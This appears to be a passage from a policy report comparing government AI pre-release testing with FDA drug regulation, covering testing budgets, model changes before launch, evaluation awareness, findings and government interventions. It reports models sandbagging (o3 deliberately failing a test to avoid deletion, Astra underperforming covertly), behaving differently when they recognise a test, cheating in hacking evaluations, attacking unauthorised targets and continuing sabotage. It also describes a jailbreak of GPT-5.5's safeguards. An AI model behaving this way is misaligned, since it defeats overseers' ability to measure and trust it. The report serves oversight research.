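| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, tasks on a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

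The gains on the two software benchmarks are small mainly because the usual budgets are already large. When AISI started from only 1 million tokens, increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a much larger one made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

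The method may overstate what a user would get in practice. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues counted the attempt as a success if any answer was right. In half of the attempts, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it.

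Whether that is realistic depends on the danger. A hacker's software can usually detect at once whether it has broken in, so it can keep trying. Somebody growing a virus may wait days to learn that a step failed, and may not find out why. It is therefore reasonable to speculate that large budgets matter more for hacking tests than for most biology tests, but the benchmarks didn't include tasks in dangerous biology.

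Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money to using larger budgets on this kind of task. AISI's attempts at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in McFadyen's study would cost about $3,550. Reading the 355 transcripts would take 118 hours, even if each took only 20 minutes.

Testers would take a risk by not reading the transcripts, because in July 2026 AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Some of the improvement from longer runs could therefore come from models having more time to find a shortcut. AISI has since released software that makes long transcripts easier to follow, and a program that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough. Both should help a team that has only a few days.

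Rerunning a developer's test with a larger token budget is one of the easiest ways for an independent tester to check the result. If the developer ran a hacking test with 5 million tokens and the score was still rising when the test stopped, the tester could run it again with 50 million. If the developer had already used 50 million and the score had levelled off, rerunning it with 50 million would probably add little. The tester needs to know the developer's settings to tell which case applies.

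### Whether haste leads to worse decisions

The FDA's review goals date from 1992, and researchers have used these deadlines to study whether rushed reviews let more dangerous drugs through.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff objected that the data contained errors, and the researchers corrected them but stood by their main conclusion.

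Carpenter returned to the question with a different team and more years of data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) begins by showing that the deadlines affect when the FDA decides. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines, approvals did not surge in the sixth month.

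Carpenter and colleagues then examined 337 drugs from 1993 onwards. If the FDA had approved a drug in the two months before its deadline, the odds that it would later receive a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds that it would be withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. The FDA and the companies also issued more safety alerts about these drugs. The researchers suspected that the last stages of review, when the agency works out a drug's label and how to manage its risks, suffered most.

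FDA critics disagreed again. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and accounted for those explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also criticized the 2008 study.

Errors can matter a lot here because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the FDA approved 100 of the 337 drugs just before a deadline and that six of those were later withdrawn, compared with two of the other 237. The odds ratio would be 7.5. If one of the six had the wrong approval date and belonged in the other group, the odds ratio would fall to 4.2.

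Another problem would remain even with better dates. Difficult applications take longer, so they are more likely to still be under review at the deadline. If difficult drugs are also more dangerous, they will have more safety problems later even if nobody rushed the review.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this problem by looking at dates that have no formal connection to a drug's review. Around the world, approvals rise in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times are linked to more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially if their review was unusually fast. A difficult drug has no obvious reason to be ready just before a holiday, so haste is a more convincing explanation here. But regulators may still choose which applications to finish before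 the holiday, and that choice could be related to risk.

These studies make it more likely than not that haste does some harm, but the figures of 3.27 and 6.92 are too uncertain to use as estimates of how much. The studies also cover drug reviews that last months, and the agency can miss its deadline and keep the drug off the market until it finishes. A government AI tester that runs out of time usually can't delay the release, so it must either report before it has finished testing or report after people have started using the model.

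## When the tested model differs from the released one

Developers often keep changing a model and its safeguards until launch, so a pre-release tester may report on a version that no customer uses. Even if the model stays the same, it may behave differently in a test because it can detect that it is being tested. Retesting the released version accounts for late changes, but the model can detect that test too.

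### Changes between the test and the launch

In spring 2026 OpenAI asked AISI to attack GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking misuse. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. Neither organisation seems to have said publicly whether AISI checked them later.

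OpenAI's attack campaigns with other outside experts provide some indirect evidence about the launch version, which blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified. That is reassuring about old attacks, but it doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new one. OpenAI also didn't say whether it retested AISI's jailbreak.

The model can also change between testing and release. SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April. They differed slightly from the released model, on which SecureBio planned to repeat its tests. CAISI and AISI received what OpenAI called a "representative" launch version, but outsiders can't check how closely it matched the released model. AISI's score for GPT-5.5 on expert hacking tasks was 66.7% in the system card and 71.4% in AISI's later report. The difference could reflect a different version or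 different runs.

"The released model" may also mean several products. Vetted security workers can use GPT-6 Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which relaxes some of its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of a software flaw under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A test of the standard product would therefore reveal little about what someone could do with a stolen Daybreak account. OpenAI also updated Astra's system card 26 days after release, adding an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A tester who examined Astra in August could not have tested dots as a finished product.

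### What happens when a drug's manufacturing changes

FDA approval covers a drug made in a particular way, not just its active ingredient. The application describes the ingredients, the factory, the process and the quality tests. A company that wants to change any of these must assess how the change affects the drug. The next step depends on the risk:

- For a major change, the company submits its evidence and waits for approval before it sells the drug made in the new way.
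- For a moderate change, it notifies the FDA and usually waits 30 days. It can make some changes at once, such as adding a quality test.
- For a minor change, it tells the FDA in an annual report.

Small changes to a product can cause harm. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, an anaemia drug, replaced a stabilising ingredient in the version sold outside the United States. Over the next few years, well over a hundred patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies making red blood cells. Researchers still disagree about exactly how the change caused this.

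The rules can also be too cautious. Genzyme made Myozyme, a treatment for the rare muscle disorder Pompe disease, in 160-litre tanks. When it moved to 2,000-litre tanks, the sugar chains on the protein came out slightly different, and the FDA treated the result as a new product. Until the FDA approved that product, Lumizyme, in 2010, many American adults could get the treatment only through a special access programme. In 2014, with more data, the FDA judged the two products comparable.

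US law puts no similar duty on AI developers, but a voluntary agreement could borrow the FDA's three levels. More training or looser safeguards would require a new test, while tighter safeguards could go live immediately and be tested afterwards. OpenAI fixed the flaw that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and having to wait for permission would have left users exposed for longer.

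Two measures would help and take little effort. The developer could give the tester a digital fingerprint of the model's files and safeguard settings, a short code that changes if anything in them changes. On launch day, the tester could also repeat its successful attacks against the public product. Repeating an attack takes far less time than inventing one, so AISI could probably have checked GPT-5.5 this way in an afternoon, though only against the jailbreak it already had.

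A fingerprint would show that something had changed but not whether the change mattered. Chemists can measure how closely two batches of a drug match, but nobody can yet predict how two models' behaviour will differ by comparing their weights. The tester therefore still has to run the model.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, mainly distorts tests of behaviour. A model may follow the rules in a test and break them in real work, which makes it look safer than it is. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, distorts tests of capability. A model can sandbag without recognising a test, since it might be following an instruction or reacting to an incentive.

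Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it recognized that nobody could get hurt, the 12% rate overstates the danger. AISI couldn't tell whether this was the reason, and noted that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real targets as simulated.

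The forum post *Do LLMs comply differently during tests* also reports effects in both directions when researchers adjusted the internal activity linked to test awareness in open models. When they increased awareness, QwQ complied with harmful requests 56.3% of the time instead of 36.2%. Another model, Qwen3, became more willing to comply when they suppressed its awareness.

The table shows several recent measurements. The OpenAI figures come from the company's two system cards. The Mythos Preview figure appears in Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, and the Opus 4.6 figure appears in *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS.

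| Model | What the researchers measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, early version | Apollo: written signs of awareness | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo: the same | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo, later comparison: written signs, high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, later comparison: the same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, later comparison: highest reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI: written signs in simulated coding work | 2.8% |
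| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: the same | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic: suspicion in internal activity that the model didn't write down | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI: tests the model correctly identified | 80% |

Awareness seems to be rising, but the figures measure different things. Apollo reported two scores for GPT-5.5, so even one organisation's results depend on the tests and settings it uses. Comparisons are therefore useful mainly within a single set of tests.

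Deliberate underperformance is harder to measure because, when done well, it looks like a lack of ability. IAPS recounts that in 2025 researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a planted note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers but then gave enough wrong ones to fail. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a similar reason to score below 50%, and it scored 99.6%. In 52% of those runs, however, the model wrote that it might be in a test of its behaviour, and sometimes it named the kind of test. The high score may therefore reflect either honesty or recognition of the setup.

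More worryingly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could "remain undetected when strategically underperforming in evaluations" under adversarial testing. OpenAI's researchers had told the model to do this, and the company stressed that most of its evidence about hidden behaviour came from such instructions. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the instruction lowered Astra's score from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded in the system card that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

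This is evidence that Astra can deliberately underperform, but not that it does so regularly. Underperformance can't have hidden much about hacking, where OpenAI already gives the model its top rating. It matters more for biology, where OpenAI rated Astra one level below the top, and for improving AI systems, where it rated Astra below its threshold of concern. Those two ratings depend on the assumption that the model was trying.

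### Why a second test repeats the error

Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Then:

*measured rate of misbehaviour = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)*

If the real failure rate is 1%, and the model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, the measured rate is 0.1%. A developer with 50,000 runs would see about 50 failures, and a government team with 2,000 similar runs would see about two. Their estimates would agree but be ten times too low, and more runs would only make both teams more confident in the wrong number. The government's result would look like independent confirmation, but evaluation awareness would have skewed it in the same way as the developer's.

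Comparing two models' test results can be misleading if one model recognises more tests than the other. Apollo's figures for test recognition are 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra. If both models misbehaved equally often in real use, but never when they recognised a test, Astra's measured rate of misbehaviour would be about 19% lower.

The formula can also show when awareness is an unlikely explanation. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra's real rate to be as high as Sol's 36%, it would have had to recognise 99.5% of the runs as tests. That is possible, since some awareness leaves no written trace, but it is far above anything Apollo observed. So at least part of the improvement is probably real. Apollo, which had only three days, was more cautious and considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence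 about the model's alignment either way.

### Where the comparison with drugs stops

Unlike a drug, the people involved in a drug trial can notice the trial and respond to it. Some patients' blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it, and participants may take their pills more reliably because someone is counting them. A doctor who wants to enrol a patient in a depression trial may rate the symptoms as slightly worse than they are. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) similarly compares language models' awareness of evaluation to psychology studies in which people act differently because they know they are being tested.

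Patients in a drug trial may behave differently because they know they are being studied. Random assignment and blinding correct for most of this, because patients on the drug and on placebo know equally well that they are in a trial, though the results can still be a poor guide to ordinary patients. In an AI test, a control group wouldn't remove the effect, because the model being tested is also what reacts to the test.

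### More realistic tests

A natural remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's simulation of coding work starts from real tasks that its employees gave to earlier models. It keeps each conversation up to a certain point, then has the new model continue while another AI system imitates the software tools' responses. Astra wrote about being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's invented scenarios, although the two evaluations used different methods.

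OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated session 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written about a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious warnings than Sol. This is good evidence that the models' written awareness of being tested doesn't explain Astra's better results, though it can't rule out awareness they didn't write down.

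Awareness that a model doesn't put in writing may be becoming more important. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the mathematics competition problems that take a person 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, but a difference that large suggests that testers can learn less from what a model writes than they once could.

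Government testers seldom have real conversations to work from, so they usually invent scenarios. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which four Claude models worked as research agents inside an AI company. None of the models started any sabotage, but all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when AISI asked them. They may not have been thinking about this during the test. Souly and colleagues found that an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, although both could tell when asked.

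AISI also started some runs partway through a sabotage attempt to see whether the model would continue it. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. These situations are artificial, but a bad result is still informative because the model continued the sabotage even though it could have recognised the test. Opus 4.7's clean result is harder to interpret, since the model may have stopped because it recognised the test.

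Some clues come from the computer rather than the task. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw into an isolated test system and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. Giving agents more access to the real world can be dangerous, as AISI's July incident showed.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* suggests limiting what models learn about evaluations during training. This conflicts with publishing tests, because a test that outsiders can read and criticise may end up in the next model's training data. Testers could keep some scenarios private and let a few outside experts inspect them.

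### Examining internal activity

Researchers can also look for awareness inside the model. In outline, they:

1. record the model's internal activity while it reads known tests and known real requests
2. find a pattern that separates the two
3. check how strongly the pattern appears in a new test
4. weaken or strengthen the pattern and run the test again to see whether the behaviour changes.

Work of this kind produced the 29% figure for Mythos Preview, which reading the transcripts could not have revealed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that awareness of being tested was highest in the scenarios where it matters most, such as those about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. An average awareness rate can therefore understate the problem in those scenarios.

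The last step provides the best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), of Apollo Research, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. If a government team got the same result on a new model, it would have good reason to distrust the developer's clean results.

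However, the pattern may represent something broader, such as text that looks artificial, and weakening it may disturb the model in other ways. The QwQ and Qwen3 results also suggest that a finding about one model may not hold for another. If the developer of a closed model ran the analysis for the tester, the tester would again have to trust the developer's report.

AISI tried ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance in an exercise it published in December 2025. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Extra training on the task did bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. This uncertainty hardly matters in a capability test, since the tester wants to know the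 most the model can do. The chance to bring out hidden ability is probably the best argument for letting government testers train a model and not just prompt it.

### Behaviour in real use

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a useful precedent. They contained software that detected an official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. Further laboratory tests would have produced the same low readings. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, whereas a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

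The AI equivalent is to apply the same monitor to tests and to real use. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor raised 34 serious warnings about Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about six per 10,000. If it raised 30 per 10,000 in similar real work, the simulation would be missing most of the problem. OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in most products where the model can use tools, so it should be able to compare the two rates. A government tester could ask for both without seeing any customer's conversations.

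Real use should also reveal some underperformance in tests, because people will notice if a model does better for paying customers than it did when tested. But this works worst for the most dangerous abilities, since hardly anyone openly uses a model to design a pathogen. The monitor can also miss things, especially if the model writes down less of its reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledged that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes.

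### Testing after release

When outside testers examine the public product, it is clear which version they tested. OpenAI continued to test the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models during a preview period and promised to run automated attacks throughout their deployment. It had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) to search for universal jailbreaks. Alongside the developer's own testing, an outside team can still check that promised fixes are in place.

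When testers examine a model after its release, users, including malicious ones, have it too. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for releasing models in stages, with live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. A tester could then examine the final version while only a small group is using it. Under the American executive order, government testers could repeat their tests while only the trusted partners have the model, and the results would apply to the public version as long as the developer doesn't change the model again before launch.

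## From a finding to a changed decision

Finding a serious flaw before launch prevents harm only if the developer, or someone with power over the developer, then fixes the product, limits who can use it, postpones it or cancels it. If a test has a 50% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, and the finding has a 40% chance of leading to an effective response, the test prevents on average 20% of the harm the flaw would have caused. Doubling the chance of a response would help as much as doubling the chance of detection.

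Government AI testers in the United States have to persuade the developer to act on their findings, unlike the FDA, which can withhold a drug's approval until the sponsor answers its objections.

### How often the FDA refuses a drug

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 applications submitted between 2000 and 2012 for drugs with new active ingredients. The FDA approved 151 of the drugs (50%) at the first attempt. It approved another 71 after the sponsors reapplied, with a median delay of 435 days, bringing the total approved during the study to 222 (73.5%).

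The FDA often refuses a drug because the evidence is too poor to show whether it is safe and effective, so the 151 first refusals, and even the 80 drugs that never won approval, can't all be counted as dangerous products that the reviewers caught. In 24 of the first refusals, the right dose was uncertain. Another 20 drugs beat a placebo but seemed too weak compared with existing treatments. The FDA turned down 23 drugs that it considered safe and effective because of problems with manufacturing or the label.

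Safety problems were about as common among the drugs that were never approved (43 of 80) as among those approved later (37 of 71). The FDA had found efficacy problems with 61 of the 80 but only 28 of the 71. Sponsors could apparently resolve many of the safety concerns, perhaps with more data or a different dose.

The clearest candidates for catches are 11 drugs that had more deaths in trials than the treatments they were compared with. The FDA approved none of them during the study. Some of the differences may still have been due to chance, since an equally safe drug will have more deaths than its comparator in nearly half of all trials.

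A refusal also doesn't show what the sponsor would have done without a regulator. Some sponsors would have dropped a drug linked to extra deaths anyway, and others would have sold it. When the FDA refused a drug that later turned out to be good, the review delayed patients' access by more than a year. The number of refusals is therefore much better evidence of the FDA's power than of the harm it prevented.

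### Rofecoxib

Even a regulator with that much power over new drugs can struggle once a drug is on sale. In 1999 the FDA approved rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller in the same class as celecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen.

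Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach problems. But by the FDA's count, 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck's article in the New England Journal of Medicine had included only 17 of the 20.

Merck argued that naproxen was preventing heart attacks, as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib wasn't causing them. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule this out. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference, and low-dose aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. There were only 24 heart attacks in total, so chance could have exaggerated the difference, and Merck's explanation might have been partly right.

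In February 2001 an FDA reviewer wrote that the label should describe the heart findings in its section on warnings, and an advisory committee agreed that doctors needed to know about them. But at that time the FDA couldn't order a company to change a label. It could only negotiate or begin the slow process of taking the drug off the market. The new label came out 14 months later, in April 2002, with the heart findings under "precautions", a less prominent section than "warnings".

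Doctors kept prescribing rofecoxib widely, and Merck sold about $2.5 billion of it in 2003. Another Merck trial settled the question. It compared rofecoxib with a placebo in about 2,600 people to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

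If ordinary patients had the same extra risk, rofecoxib caused about 7,200 additional events per million patient-years of use. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They extrapolated from trials and one health plan's records, so the true number could lie outside that range. But even a tenth of the lower estimate would be 8,800 cases, and much of the harm came after the reviewer's memo.

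A stronger warning in 2001 might have kept many people with heart disease off the drug, though some patients would have taken it anyway. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order changes to safety labels and to require further studies of drugs already on sale.

### Aducanumab

With rofecoxib the FDA had too little power. With aducanumab it had enough, and its leaders overruled the people who doubted the drug.

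Aducanumab is an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two trials of the same design with about 1,640 patients each, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When Biogen added later data, one trial looked positive. Patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

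The FDA's statistical reviewer concluded that the trials didn't provide substantial evidence of a benefit, but the clinical side of the agency found the positive trial persuasive. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether that trial, on its own, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The measure was amyloid, and the FDA hadn't asked the advisers to vote on it. Three advisers resigned. Congressional investigators later criticized how closely FDA officials had worked with Biogen before the approval.

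The decision had some basis. In a later trial, lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27%, which makes it somewhat more plausible that aducanumab had a small effect. But aducanumab carried a lot of risk for a benefit that nobody had clearly demonstrated. About 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain that showed up on scans, usually without serious symptoms, compared with 10% on placebo.

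When the first decision-maker ignores a finding, others can still act on it, but only if they know about it. The objections to aducanumab had an effect outside the FDA because its reviews and the advisers' votes were public. European regulators declined to approve the drug, several large American hospitals wouldn't give it, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Few people took the drug, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would discontinue it.

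### When FDA reviewers disagree

Disputes like the one over aducanumab are more common than the publicity suggests. In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) read the FDA's published files on all 174 new drugs it approved between 2011 and 2015. For 42 of them (24%), they found at least one disagreement among the agency's reviewers or leaders. Most disagreements concerned the conditions of approval, such as safety warnings or further studies. For 12 drugs, reviewers or leaders disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all.

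MacGregor and colleagues looked only at approved drugs, so whoever opposed approval in those 12 cases lost. The study can't show how often objectors win, because drugs the FDA refuses have no approval file. The objectors may still have influenced the terms of approval, since 11 of the 12 drugs came with a requirement for further study or a programme to manage risks, though such conditions are common for new drugs in general.

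Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, found that the FDA later took safety action, such as adding a warning, on 38% of the drugs that its staff had disagreed about and on 62% of the others. If the doubters were usually right, the disputed drugs should have caused more trouble later and so had the higher rate.

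Eadie and colleagues suggest that the arguments led the FDA to deal with risks before approval. In support of this, 48% of the disputed drugs went on sale with a boxed warning, compared with 31% of the rest. A drug that already has a strong warning is less likely to need a new one later.

That explanation is plausible but not established. Doctors may have prescribed the disputed drugs less, which would give rare side effects fewer chances to appear. The FDA may also have watched some kinds of drug more closely than others. Still, the study weakens the argument that an objection is wasted whenever the product is approved anyway.

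### What has happened after government AI tests

A government AI test can lead to a quick repair, a restricted release, a delay or a refusal. The public record contains something like each of these, but government testing played a clear part only in the repairs.

Even OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent was the developer's decision. It was probably an easy one, because the fix was quick and leaving the flaw would have been embarrassing.

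GPT-5.6 is the best example of a release restricted at the government's request. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the model's release because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

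The request changed OpenAI's launch plans, and the company at first gave the model only to a small group of partners. McNeal also reports that the government was reviewing the model at the time. But neither the government nor OpenAI seems to have published a test result that prompted the restriction, and officials might have asked for it simply because they expected the model to be good at hacking.

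Developers also restrict models without being asked, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. In September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public over safety concerns and gave it only a limited release, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). No public information connects that decision to a government test.

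The recent delays also look like the developers' own choices. On 28 September, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behaviour, and it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The same day, AISI published its findings about the unauthorized attacks that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had made in simulations. AISI's work may have contributed to OpenAI's caution, since both concerned models that exceed their permissions. But OpenAI credited its own staff, and it was also due to meet the president and the rest of the industry at the White House the next day.

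In November Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on security and new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Here too, the company decided on the delay and set the standard for ending it.

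The nearest thing to a refusal came after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Two weeks later, the government let some American companies use Mythos, as Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

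The reason for the order is only partly known. According to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026), the government gave Anthropic no specific details of its concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026) similarly reported that officials had found ways past the safeguards. It isn't clear whether they did so through formal testing, informally or with someone else's help.

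A jailbreak alone would be a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. It would be a better reason if the jailbreak was unusually easy, or if Fable 5 was much more dangerous than its competitors once the safeguards failed.

| Response | Case | Government's part | Developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI found the attack | OpenAI chose to fix it |
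| Restricted release | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Asked for a staggered release and approved customers | OpenAI agreed |
| Restricted release | Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | None publicly known | Google's decision |
| Delay | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None publicly known | OpenAI's decision, after its researchers raised concerns |
| Withdrawal after release | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Ordered an end to foreign access | Anthropic took both models offline |

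In the repair, a published finding led directly to a small change. In the two large interventions, the government changed what a company did, but no published test explains why it intervened. Both also came before officials had finished the testing framework under Executive Order 14409. They are good evidence that the government can stop a release when it wants to, but poor evidence that it bases that decision on its testers' findings.

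### The dispute over British access

AISI has even less leverage than its American counterpart. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it can't legally compel a company to share a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, it became clear that AISI also depends on the American government's goodwill.

Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before its release that month caused concern in the British government, according to the Financial Times report relayed by Ticong. Only selected American organizations could use it. Fable 5.1, which is generally available, runs on the same underlying model but blocks some of the sensitive work in hacking and biology that Mythos 5.1 allows. AISI could therefore examine Fable 5.1, as anyone could, but not Mythos 5.1, which would best show what the underlying model can do.

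On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, and called this the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out".

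The official's account is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Mythos 5 in July, after the US government had restricted that model to selected American organizations. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the government had made exceptions.

It is also unclear who was responsible for AISI not getting to test Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing for the second time in a month. Politico's account, however, suggests the company was going along with the White House. Anthropic said only that it was working with the government to expand access to partners in the United States and abroad.

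The White House then reversed its request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The restriction was public for less than three weeks, but one important model had already gone untested. Nothing prevents a future administration, or a developer, from doing the same.

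If a model can break into well-protected systems, a government has good reason to want to test it first, so it can secure its own systems before more people get access. But the two governments could have tested at the same time, as they had in 2024. Testing one after the other leaves the second tester with fewer days, and it may not have enough.

### Findings that stay secret

A tester that can't block a release can still publish its findings, so that customers, journalists and legislators can put pressure on the developer. The reported June 2026 halt to CAISI's public reports took away most of this influence. It also intensified a debate in Washington about who should assess AI systems, according to Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

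In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which is some evidence that it values government testing, or at least prefers it to the alternatives. A company that wanted weak oversight would have had no reason to ask for a larger CAISI budget.

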